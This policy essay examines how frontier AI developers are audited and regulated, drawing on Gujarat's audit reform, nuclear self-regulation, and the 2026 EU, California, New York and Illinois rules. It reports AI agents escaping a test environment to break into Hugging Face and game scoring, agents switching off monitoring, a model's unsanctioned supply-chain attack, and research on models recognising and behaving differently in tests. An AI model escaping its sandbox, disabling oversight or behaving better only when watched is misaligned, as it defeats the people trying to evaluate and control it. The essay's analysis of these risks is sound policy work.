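Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory met the limit. The reform cut this share by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully when the factory was not their customer, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people.

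Pollution from the factories also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and limiting the influence of the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were genuine. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300.

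The share of readings that met the legal limit barely changed. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, because honest audits reduced pollution only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened to close factories or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

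The trial tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. The auditors' reported readings jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. But two years may not have been long enough for auditors to start bribing the people who checked them.

### Who pays the people who test AI?

AI evaluators resemble the old Gujarat auditors in some respects.

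| | Gujarat before the reform | Gujarat after the reform | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | Random assignment | Usually the developer |
| Who pays | The factory | A central pool | The developer, a charity or a government |
| Who checks the auditor's work | Hardly anyone | Independent engineers repeat 20% of readings | Nobody routinely |
| Who acts on a bad result | The regulator | The regulator | Mostly the developer |

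Some evaluators are businesses that sell their tests to AI developers, which creates an obvious conflict of interest. Others have avoided this conflict. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, and Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government. But both have relied on developers for access to unreleased models. An evaluator that embarrasses a company may not get access again, so it has a reason to be tactful even if the company doesn't pay it.

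A government could copy most of the Gujarat reform. Developers would pay into a fund, a public body would assign the evaluators, and a second team would repeat some of their tests. This would cost very little compared with training a frontier model. Random assignment would be less useful than in Gujarat, where dozens of audit firms took part, because few organisations can properly test a frontier model. Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer's systems work, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex audits.

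AI evaluators do not yet agree on how to measure most of the dangers they look for, whereas two engineers measuring pollution with the same equipment should get similar readings. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, much as factories in Gujarat that knew their audit dates could run their filters properly for the day.

### Nuclear plants as hostages

A company may also watch its rivals because it will suffer for their mistakes. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Americans blamed the whole nuclear industry, and plant owners realised that another accident anywhere in the country could ruin them all. This made them "hostages of each other", a phrase Trout takes from a history by Joseph Rees.

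Within a year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It inspects plants, grades them and circulates lessons from accidents and near misses. Much of its influence comes from embarrassing badly run companies in front of their peers. It can also apply stronger pressure, because a plant must belong to the institute to buy insurance from the industry's mutual insurer, which uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. According to Trout, the institute once got a plant owner's two most senior executives dismissed by passing damaging information to the federal regulator.

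Trout considers the nuclear industry an unusually effective case of self-regulation. But the institute's contribution is hard to separate from that of the federal regulator, which also became stricter after 1979 and could close a plant. Inspectors from both bodies missed acid damage to the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. When workers found it in 2002, the acid had eaten almost through the lid.

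American chemical companies had a similar shock in 1984, when a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Their trade association responded with a programme, Responsible Care, whose members promised to follow codes on safety and pollution. Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied it in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using companies' reported toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. Members polluted more than other companies in the same lines of business and were reducing their pollution more slowly. At that time, no outsider inspected them and they faced no serious penalty for ignoring the codes, so a dirty company could join to improve its image.

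The programme may have done better at preventing accidents. A later study by Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran found that it reduced accidents at members' plants by about two thirds. Explosions make the news and damage every chemical company's reputation, but routine emissions rarely do. If both studies are right, mutual policing works best on harms that the public notices and blames on the whole industry.

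### Could AI developers police each other?

A disaster at one AI developer could bring strict rules or a loss of customers for all of them, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. Trout adds that even well-meaning developers need to check each other's judgement. If ten developers each have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe, there is about a 40% chance that at least one releases such a model. Requiring rivals to review each decision before release would catch some of those mistakes.

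But AI developers compete directly with each other, unlike most nuclear plant owners in 1979. American power companies usually had a monopoly in their own region, so a company lost no customers by teaching another how to run a reactor safely. An AI developer that explains how it made a model reliable may lose customers to the company it helped.

AI developers have an association, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It funds research. In March 2025 it announced an agreement to share safety information, but it has published few details of how the sharing works. It has no inspections or penalties, so it looks more like the chemical industry's Responsible Care program in its early years than the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

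Closer cooperation might break competition law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that Anthropic asked the US government in 2024 which kinds of safety cooperation were legal. Later that year, the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors without replacing them. A company that loses a private competition case in the United States pays three times the damage, so even a small chance of losing may lead lawyers to advise against cooperating.

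The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing test methods or accident reports is fairly safe if the companies leave out prices and product plans. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results. An agreement to pause development is much riskier, because courts are hostile to competitors jointly restricting what they produce. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding among engineers, who had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the engineers could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous, which is much the same claim AI developers would be making if they agreed to slow down.

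Competition law gives companies little excuse for not sharing safety research, but it is a real obstacle to a joint pause. In most race models, a pause would reduce the danger more than sharing research would. Felstead suggests new guidance, and legislation modelled on existing laws that protect joint research. A law written for research might not cover a pause, so Congress would probably have to explicitly allow one, or a regulator would have to order it.

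Trout's compulsory mutual insurer would be another way to make cooperation legal. Developers would own it jointly, elect its board and set safety conditions for each other with the government's approval. It would have the inspections and penalties that Responsible Care lacked. Established companies would also have a say over whether a newcomer could get the insurance it needed to operate, so a public regulator would need the power to overrule them.

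## How strong are the AI safety rules now in force?

By December 2026, several governments could penalise an AI developer for neglecting safety, but most of their rules let the developer decide what safety required. The European Union and California had laws in force, and similar laws were about to take effect in New York and Illinois. The US federal government had no such law, but it was the only one of these governments to have forced a company to take advanced models off the market.

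### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents and may not punish safety staff who report a serious danger. California State Assembly staff called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

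The law sets no minimum level of safety. A developer chooses its own thresholds and precautions, and can later weaken them if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

The EU's AI Act requires more. It covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must test these models, reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A 2025 code of practice sets out the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories send their safety frameworks and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office, and normally have to let independent evaluators test the model. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models itself, restricting their sale and fining developers.

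New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but gives companies less time to report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Test models, reduce severe risks, protect models from theft | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
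| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Who checks | The Commission's AI Office | The state Attorney General | A new state office and the Attorney General |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

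Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, though the audits don't start until 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Chinese rules in force since August 2023 generally require a company to pass a security assessment and register its chatbot with the authorities before offering it to the public. But the assessment concentrates on what the chatbot writes, especially about politics, and the rules exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. So although the rules are stricter than Western laws about releasing a model, they do little about one that might escape its developer's control during testing.

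### The federal government's improvised veto

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order did not require licences. But on 12 June, three days after Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on sale, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

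Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology away from foreign rivals and enemies. They let the government act within days, which would be useful if a model turned out to be dangerous just after its release. However, they contain no published test of whether an AI model is safe, so a developer cannot know in advance what it must do to pass. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary court review. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information.

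A government with this power could use it to protect the public, reward a political ally or punish a critic, and outsiders would struggle to tell which. Anthropic was already fighting the Department of War over its limits on military use when the Commerce Department issued the June order. The timing doesn't show that the order was retaliation, since Anthropic itself had said its Mythos models were unusually good at hacking. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic now lists the government's actions and attitudes among the risks to its revenue and reputation.

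### Does breaking the rules pay?

A fine deters a company that cares only about profit if

q × F > C

Here q is the chance that the authorities catch the breach and fine the company, F is the fine, and C is what the company would lose by obeying. The left side is the expected penalty.

The maximum penalty Anthropic could face for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or about $185 million a day, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). At that rate, the company takes in $1 million in less than eight minutes.

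If obeying a rule delayed a new model by a month, and Anthropic lost 5% of that month's sales as a result, it would lose $283 million. The 5% is a guess, and the loss could be much larger if a rival released a better model in the meantime. A fine of 3% of turnover would be about $2 billion at the third-quarter rate.

| Chance of a fine | Expected penalty if the fine is $1 million | Expected penalty if the fine is 3% of turnover |
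|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 | $102 million |
| 14% | $140,000 | $286 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $1 billion |
| 100% | $1 million | $2 billion |

The Californian fine would not deter the company even if it were certain to be imposed. The European fine would deter it if the chance of the maximum fine were about 14% or more.

These figures overstate the cost of obeying, because a company that sells less also spends less on computing power. If half of the lost sales would have been profit, the delay costs $142 million, and the European fine deters the company if the chance of having to pay it is at least about 7%. The $1 million fine is still far too small to deter the company.

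But the figures also overstate the European fine. The Commission calculates the limit from turnover in the preceding financial year, which for a fast-growing company may be much lower than its current sales. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at almost $20 billion a year, so its 2025 turnover must have been lower, and a fine decided in 2026 could not have reached $600 million. The chance of such a fine would have had to be at least 47% to outweigh a loss of $283 million. Investigations usually take a year or more, and the growth in turnover during that time partly solves this problem. But regulators tend to reserve the maximum fine for the worst offenders.

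An order to stop selling a model can cost much more than a fine. If the two models Anthropic withdrew in June had brought in just a tenth of its sales at the third-quarter rate, 19 days without them would have cost about $350 million. The Commission's power to restrict sales is therefore probably a stronger deterrent than its power to fine, at least for a company with many European customers.

### Following your own rules

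SB 53 makes some breaches easy to catch, because anyone can compare what a company promised with what it published. The Midas Project made such a comparison for OpenAI in September 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In May, OpenAI had published the framework the law requires, promising to assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four areas: hacking, mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

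OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its older Preparedness Framework, and said the new document only explained how its existing practices met the law. That answer is reasonable for hacking, where OpenAI had publicly given Astra its highest rating, but poor for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework doesn't assess.

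Only the Attorney General can seek the fine, so the Midas Project can't enforce the law even if it is right. If fined $1 million for each of three releases, OpenAI would owe $3 million.

A company can avoid even this risk by promising less. Anthropic supported SB 53, but instead of submitting its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy under the law, it published a separate compliance document. Gallagher complains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this document defines risk tiers without tying them to binding precautions. Anthropic's most specific promises therefore remained voluntary, and two months later it dropped the most demanding one, its promise to pause. A sensible lawyer would probably have advised keeping precise promises out of the compliance document, since vague ones rarely lead to fines.

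### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack. Hundreds of AI agents, which carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents were getting out, and discovered the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. METR, an evaluator that investigated the attack, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

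No law stopped OpenAI from running the test, and SB 53 may not have required the company to report what happened. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI and the state could dispute whether that clause applies here.

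California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The first page of his complaint names two laws, both decades older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and misleading business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that endangers a whole community, such as polluting a river. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. He also says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

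The older laws offer the state stronger remedies than SB 53 does. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The Unfair Competition Law also allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and a court can count thousands of violations in a single case. Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million under California's consumer laws for misleading people about its pelvic implants.

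The state still has a difficult case because it must persuade a court that the tests threatened the public, even though they mainly harmed other technology companies. OpenAI answers that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has added since July. Courts are also slow. California cities and counties sued the makers of lead paint for public nuisance in 2000 and settled for $305 million in 2019. If this case took as long, developers would release several generations of AI models before it ended.

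Four days before the state sued, a group of charities and campaigners filed a more ambitious suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the SpaceX companies that run xAI. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they want a court to halt further development. Like the state, they rely on the Unfair Competition Law, but private plaintiffs can use it only if they have lost money or property. Courts also rarely stop a whole industry.

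Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) bases much of its argument on the companies' own statements, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go very badly and the warning in Anthropic's prospectus about uninsurable harm. This is a clever use of disclosure, but executives may stop giving such warnings if they see them quoted in lawsuits, which is an argument for requiring companies to disclose risks.

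### Does European law cover internal tests?

The European Commission could be the first regulator to use a law written for AI against a frontier developer. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about break-ins by their models, including whether any organisations in the EU were affected. Anthropic had disclosed that Claude reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or January. The Commission itself says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

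The Commission first has to show that the AI Act applies, which lawyers dispute (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, so the companies can argue that the exemption applies.

The Commission could answer that the exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked real organisations. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, so an accidental escape may not count. A better answer is that the Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that arise from a model's development as well as its sale. The mention of development would mean very little if everything before the sale were exempt. On this reading, the companies would have breached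 the Act by assessing the risk of their tests poorly, and the break-ins would be the evidence.

If the companies win this argument, a developer could use a powerful unreleased model internally for months before most of the Act's duties applied to it, even though such use may pose the greatest danger. The Commission might ask for an amendment, but a quick one seems unlikely after the delays to other parts of the Act.

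### What the rules leave out

California's rules partly cover models used only inside a company. A large developer's framework must address the dangers of internal use, and the developer must regularly send the state a confidential summary of its assessments. But it doesn't have to publish a report on a model until it offers the model to outsiders, and the state cannot order it to stop using a model on the basis of a worrying summary.

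The Western laws let developers release a model without prior approval. The European Commission can act against a model already on sale, and a Californian developer only has to publish its report by launch day. Unlike a drug company, a developer can release its product with incomplete evidence and argue about the evidence afterwards.

None of these laws limits how fast a company may make its AI more capable, although speed is a main source of danger in most models of an AI race. OpenAI and Anthropic supported a comprehensive federal bill, but it was still before Congress when California sued OpenAI, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026).

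### A base to build on, or paperwork?

Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, thinks laws based on companies' own frameworks will lead to weak frameworks. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update made a model materially better. In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for the model it was supposedly based on. Google first said the older model's evaluations applied, then said it had run more tests, which it had not published before the launch. xAI adopted a rule in 2025 against deploying any model that lied in more than half of the cases in a standard honesty test. A week later it released one that lied in 71.9% of them, and said the limit did not apply to a coding model.

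The xAI release came before SB 53 took effect, so it shows only how companies behaved when their frameworks had no legal force. The Google case is more relevant because by then the law required companies to follow their frameworks. Google could still decide what its own promise meant, and no independent body had to agree before the launch.

Gallagher reports that Dean Ball, a policy analyst, considers SB 53's flexibility a strength because the technology changes so quickly that precautions written into law in 2025 might already be useless, and because the companies' engineers know more about it than legislators do. Testing methods are also unsettled. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so if a law relied on a particular test, models could soon pass it merely because they had learned how.

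This is a good reason for legislators not to write the technical standards, but it doesn't follow that each company should write its own. In accounting, an expert body supervised by a federal regulator writes the rules for American companies, and it can change them without waiting for Congress. Gallagher suggests something similar for AI, based on a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which the government decides what safety must achieve and licensed private bodies work out how to measure it.

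Supporters of disclosure can also point out that the state laws are getting stricter. Within about a year, California required public frameworks, New York shortened the deadline for reporting incidents, and Illinois added audits. Public frameworks let the Midas Project identify a possible breach without inside information, and OpenAI's reports about agents that switched off their monitoring gave Bonta material for his case. Without those disclosures, a state might not know enough to propose a stricter rule or to sue.

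But Gallagher is right about incentives. A $1 million fine gives a developer almost no reason to delay a valuable model, and better disclosure won't change that. California could fix this with one amendment tying the fine to revenue, as the EU does. The standards would be harder to fix. If Illinois's auditors only check whether a company has followed its own framework, the company with the vaguest framework will pass most easily.

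## Do the conditions for past successes hold for AI?

Six conditions helped earlier safety rules succeed against industry opposition. AI clearly meets one of them, a split industry, but regulators lack a measurable standard and enough time to correct errors. The other three hold for only some dangers. AI may also differ from the older industries because its worst accidents could be irreversible and rival states want to build it first.

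### Visible harm with a clear cause: partly met

Investigators can trace some AI accidents quite well, because AI agents leave records of what they did. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published an inquiry into its own testing. The institute examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on.

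However, the developer usually holds the records, and OpenAI learned of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face from Hugging Face itself. Misuse is harder to trace, since a criminal who writes malicious software with a chatbot may leave no sign of which chatbot they used.

The worst harms feared from AI have not happened. The RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) argues that nuclear policy rested on well-defined scenarios of war and on public memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Scenarios of AI catastrophe lacked the same detail and rigour. The break-ins of 2026 made loss of control easier to picture, but they killed nobody, and politicians can still dismiss the larger danger as speculation.

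### A measurable standard: not met

Regulators can measure how much computing power a developer used or how many dangerous requests a filter blocks, but neither measurement shows that a model is safe. Tests can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but a test that finds none may have been too weak. AISI has warned that tests with small computing budgets can understate a model's hacking abilities, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

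AI models can also recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one random record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best, so the problem is probably growing.

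Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently, and the evidence on that is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled simulated robots. In hazardous runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely 24% of the time when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and 39% of the time otherwise. But in one run, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct answer in a test, then poured a substance anyway because the operator had told it to.

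Those runs may have differed in other ways. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research that provides better evidence, because the researchers altered the model's reasoning themselves. Covert misbehaviour rose when they suppressed thoughts about being tested and fell when they added such thoughts. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a later study in which similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models.

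Safety claims can rest on weak evidence even when no model is deceiving anyone. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, but METR thought the survey showed little about overall risk, in part because of its sample size and framing.

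Governments could still set standards for filters, protection against theft and incident reporting. But they have no equivalent of the boiler pressure test for the danger that a model will pursue its own goals. Unlike a boiler, a model may be able to detect that it is being tested and act differently.

### An affordable fix: partly met

Anthropic judged the cost of its misuse filters reasonable, but such filters work only while the developer controls the model. A developer that gives up this control by publishing the model's weights can instead remove dangerous material from the training data. AISI found that this method was effective for protein models, but that its effect might not last if someone trains the model further.

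Nobody has a reliable way to make a highly capable model pursue what its makers intend. A strict rule might speed up the search for one, much as the prospect of regulation led chemical companies to find substitutes for CFCs sooner than they expected. But chemists could measure whether a substitute destroyed ozone, while alignment researchers cannot yet tell with confidence when they have succeeded, especially if the model recognises their tests. Until they can, the dependable way to avoid the danger is the expensive one of holding back the most capable models.

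### A split industry: met

AI companies disagreed more openly in 2026 than carmakers or drug companies did in the 1960s. Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed over limits on military use. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI favoured slower development, while the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed it. Anthropic and the president of OpenAI also funded opposing political campaigns.

The argument over perplexity as a measure of progress is milder, because both OpenAI and Anthropic say they want some way to pace development. Agreement between them could help a law pass, provided other large companies do not unite against it.

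Anthropic could gain from mandatory testing, much as DuPont stood to gain from limits on CFCs. A long delay would give it no such advantage, so the split among AI companies may disappear if Congress considers one.

Companies outside the AI industry could become important allies for safety campaigners, as carmakers did in the fight against leaded petrol. Banks, for example, have good reason to want rules on models that could help criminals attack them, and they have more political influence than most campaigners.

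### A regulator with its own information: partly met

Britain has a capable testing body, AISI, which reports having more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before release. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by AISI but none found by its American counterpart, CAISI.

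The American centre is much smaller. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former government officials said that officials there had also been told to report informally to the White House.

| | UK AISI | US testing centre | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money per year | £66 million | $10 million, plus a temporary loan | About $67 billion in revenue at the third-quarter rate |
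| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's total | About 5,300 |
| Access to Anthropic's unreleased models | By agreement | By agreement | Full |

The US centre's $10 million is about what Anthropic takes in every 80 minutes. Another problem is that nobody in the federal government or the companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre. Transformer reports that the centre's tests seem to have had little influence when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models in June. Britain therefore has better information about American models than the United States does, although the United States has more power over them.

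Independent evaluators can fill part of the gap, but only under conditions the developer sets. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose the redactions. A regulator with a legal right to such evidence could examine it in confidence without worrying that the company would withdraw access.

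### Time to correct errors: not met

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it now doubles about every 3.6 months.

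| Time needed in the past | Doublings at 7 months | Doublings at 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines: 5 years from thalidomide's launch | 9 | 17 |
| Ozone: 13 years from the first warning | 22 | 43 |
| Steamboats: 36 years from the first deadly explosion | 62 | 120 |

Nobody can sensibly extrapolate AI progress over most of these periods, but AI now changes a lot even before a quick law takes full effect. Illinois passed its audit law in July 2026, and the audits start in 2028. At the current rate, the length of the tasks that models can handle would double about five times in between, growing roughly thirtyfold.

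These measurements probably overstate what AI can do in ordinary work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the test tasks are much cleaner than most real jobs and need less background knowledge. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's internal records. The estimated length of tasks that AI can complete with an 80% success rate was 33 times the length found for real work at OpenAI and 41 times the length found at Google.

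A constant 33-fold gap would give regulators only about 18 more months at the current doubling rate. Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If that continues, governments have much more time. But METR's study of Anthropic estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

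Legislatures can sometimes act fast. Congress passed the 1852 steamboat law 33 days after a wreck because it already had a bill and a definite test to put in it. Governments could prepare for AI by drafting emergency powers in advance or letting an expert regulator tighten standards without a new law. That would shorten the political delay, but researchers would still need time to find out which standards work.

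### If the first disaster cannot be undone

Many safety laws are passed to prevent a repeat of a disaster that killed people and angered the public. Legislating after a disaster works only if enough people survive with the power to respond. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, a law passed afterwards would be useless. Historical examples cannot rule this out, because in all of them people were still able to regulate the industry afterwards.

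People usually reply that governments can learn from smaller or more distant harms. Most of thalidomide's victims were abroad, but Congress still changed American law. Governments agreed to the ozone treaty when most of the expected damage was still a forecast.

Smaller AI incidents have already had some effect. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused its most capable models and California sued the company. Representative Jay Obernolte said the incident showed how urgent the US testing centre's work is, FedScoop reported. He had recently proposed an amendment to raise the centre's funding to $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. The bill would provide $20 million, according to Transformer.

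Warnings have therefore produced more voluntary action than binding law. A larger incident might change that. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that there could suddenly be a lot of interest in strengthening the centre once "some scary thing happens".

A small incident is most useful when it has the same cause as the disaster it warns about. When agents break into other systems to learn how a test is scored, they reveal a fault that developers can study and perhaps correct, and that could be much more dangerous in a stronger model. A model that behaves well until nobody can stop it would give no such warning. The reply is therefore fairly strong for misuse and clumsy escape attempts, but weak for a capable model that hides its intentions.

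### How far does rivalry between states block rules?

The European Union, China and several American states have passed AI rules, even though governments often say that they cannot restrain their own AI companies while a rival state keeps developing the technology. Filters, audits and incident reports slow a developer only a little, so rivalry is a poor reason to reject them. It is a better reason to reject a long national pause, which could give another country the lead.

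Even a pause may be in a state's own interest. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing towards superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In their model, a pause is easier to sustain if a state loses less by coming second, or if neither state is sure that it can build superintelligence. Governments can reduce the loss from coming second by agreeing to share the benefits. Vermeer similarly suggests that an international AI agency should assure countries that they can benefit without building their own infrastructure.

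The ozone agreement restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and an AI agreement could similarly restrict sales of advanced chips to non-members. But no government expected CFCs to give it a decisive military advantage, and scientists could detect cheating by sampling the air. Air sampling would not reveal a secret training run, so an AI treaty would probably need inspections of data centres or records of where the chips went.

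Vermeer compares AI with other technologies that governments have tried to control. In the 1960s President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, yet only ten have ever acquired them. Controls worked best on physical things that governments could track, such as fissile material, weapons tests and missiles.

American export controls on strong encryption, which keeps digital messages secret, lasted about two decades and were much less successful. Determined users obtained the restricted products anyway, American companies lost sales to foreign rivals, and the weaker versions made for export left security holes that remained for years.

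The history of genetic engineering shows that scientists from rival countries can agree to pause research. In the 1970s researchers paused certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed the experiments under safety rules after a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, which five Soviet scientists attended. The pause held partly because the community was small and discussed mainly technical risks. Agreement was harder to reach on editing human embryos, which raised wider ethical questions and involved more commercial interests. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited in breach of his country's regulations, and he later went to prison.

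Training a frontier model, like making a nuclear weapon, currently requires scarce equipment that governments can monitor. Once a model is published, anyone can copy it, as with encryption software. Controls on chips and training therefore have a better chance of working than attempts to recall a model after publication. Vermeer warns that even hardware controls may fail if people can eventually create dangerous models on ordinary computers.

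### What experts expect from competition

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI specialists from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three. After the first and second rounds, participants saw the group's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. They rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

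One of the 24 risks was that companies or states would race and release unsafe systems. On average, participants gave this a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under existing practices (95% confidence interval: 12.0% to 21.6%). Their estimate fell to 7% for a scenario in which governments and organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks.

The participants evidently did not think competition would defeat every safeguard. But the survey did not specify the measures, so participants may have imagined different policies. The question also covered only what would happen if governments and companies acted, not how likely they were to act.

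The percentages may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. The definition of catastrophe was also broad, covering a financial loss of more than $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths. But the survey ended before the break-ins of 2026, which might have made the participants more pessimistic.

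Participants held AI developers and governments most responsible for reducing the risks and considered users and the public most vulnerable to them. Saeri and colleagues warn that developers and governments could weaken together, because a developer under competitive pressure has a reason to lobby the government for weaker rules.
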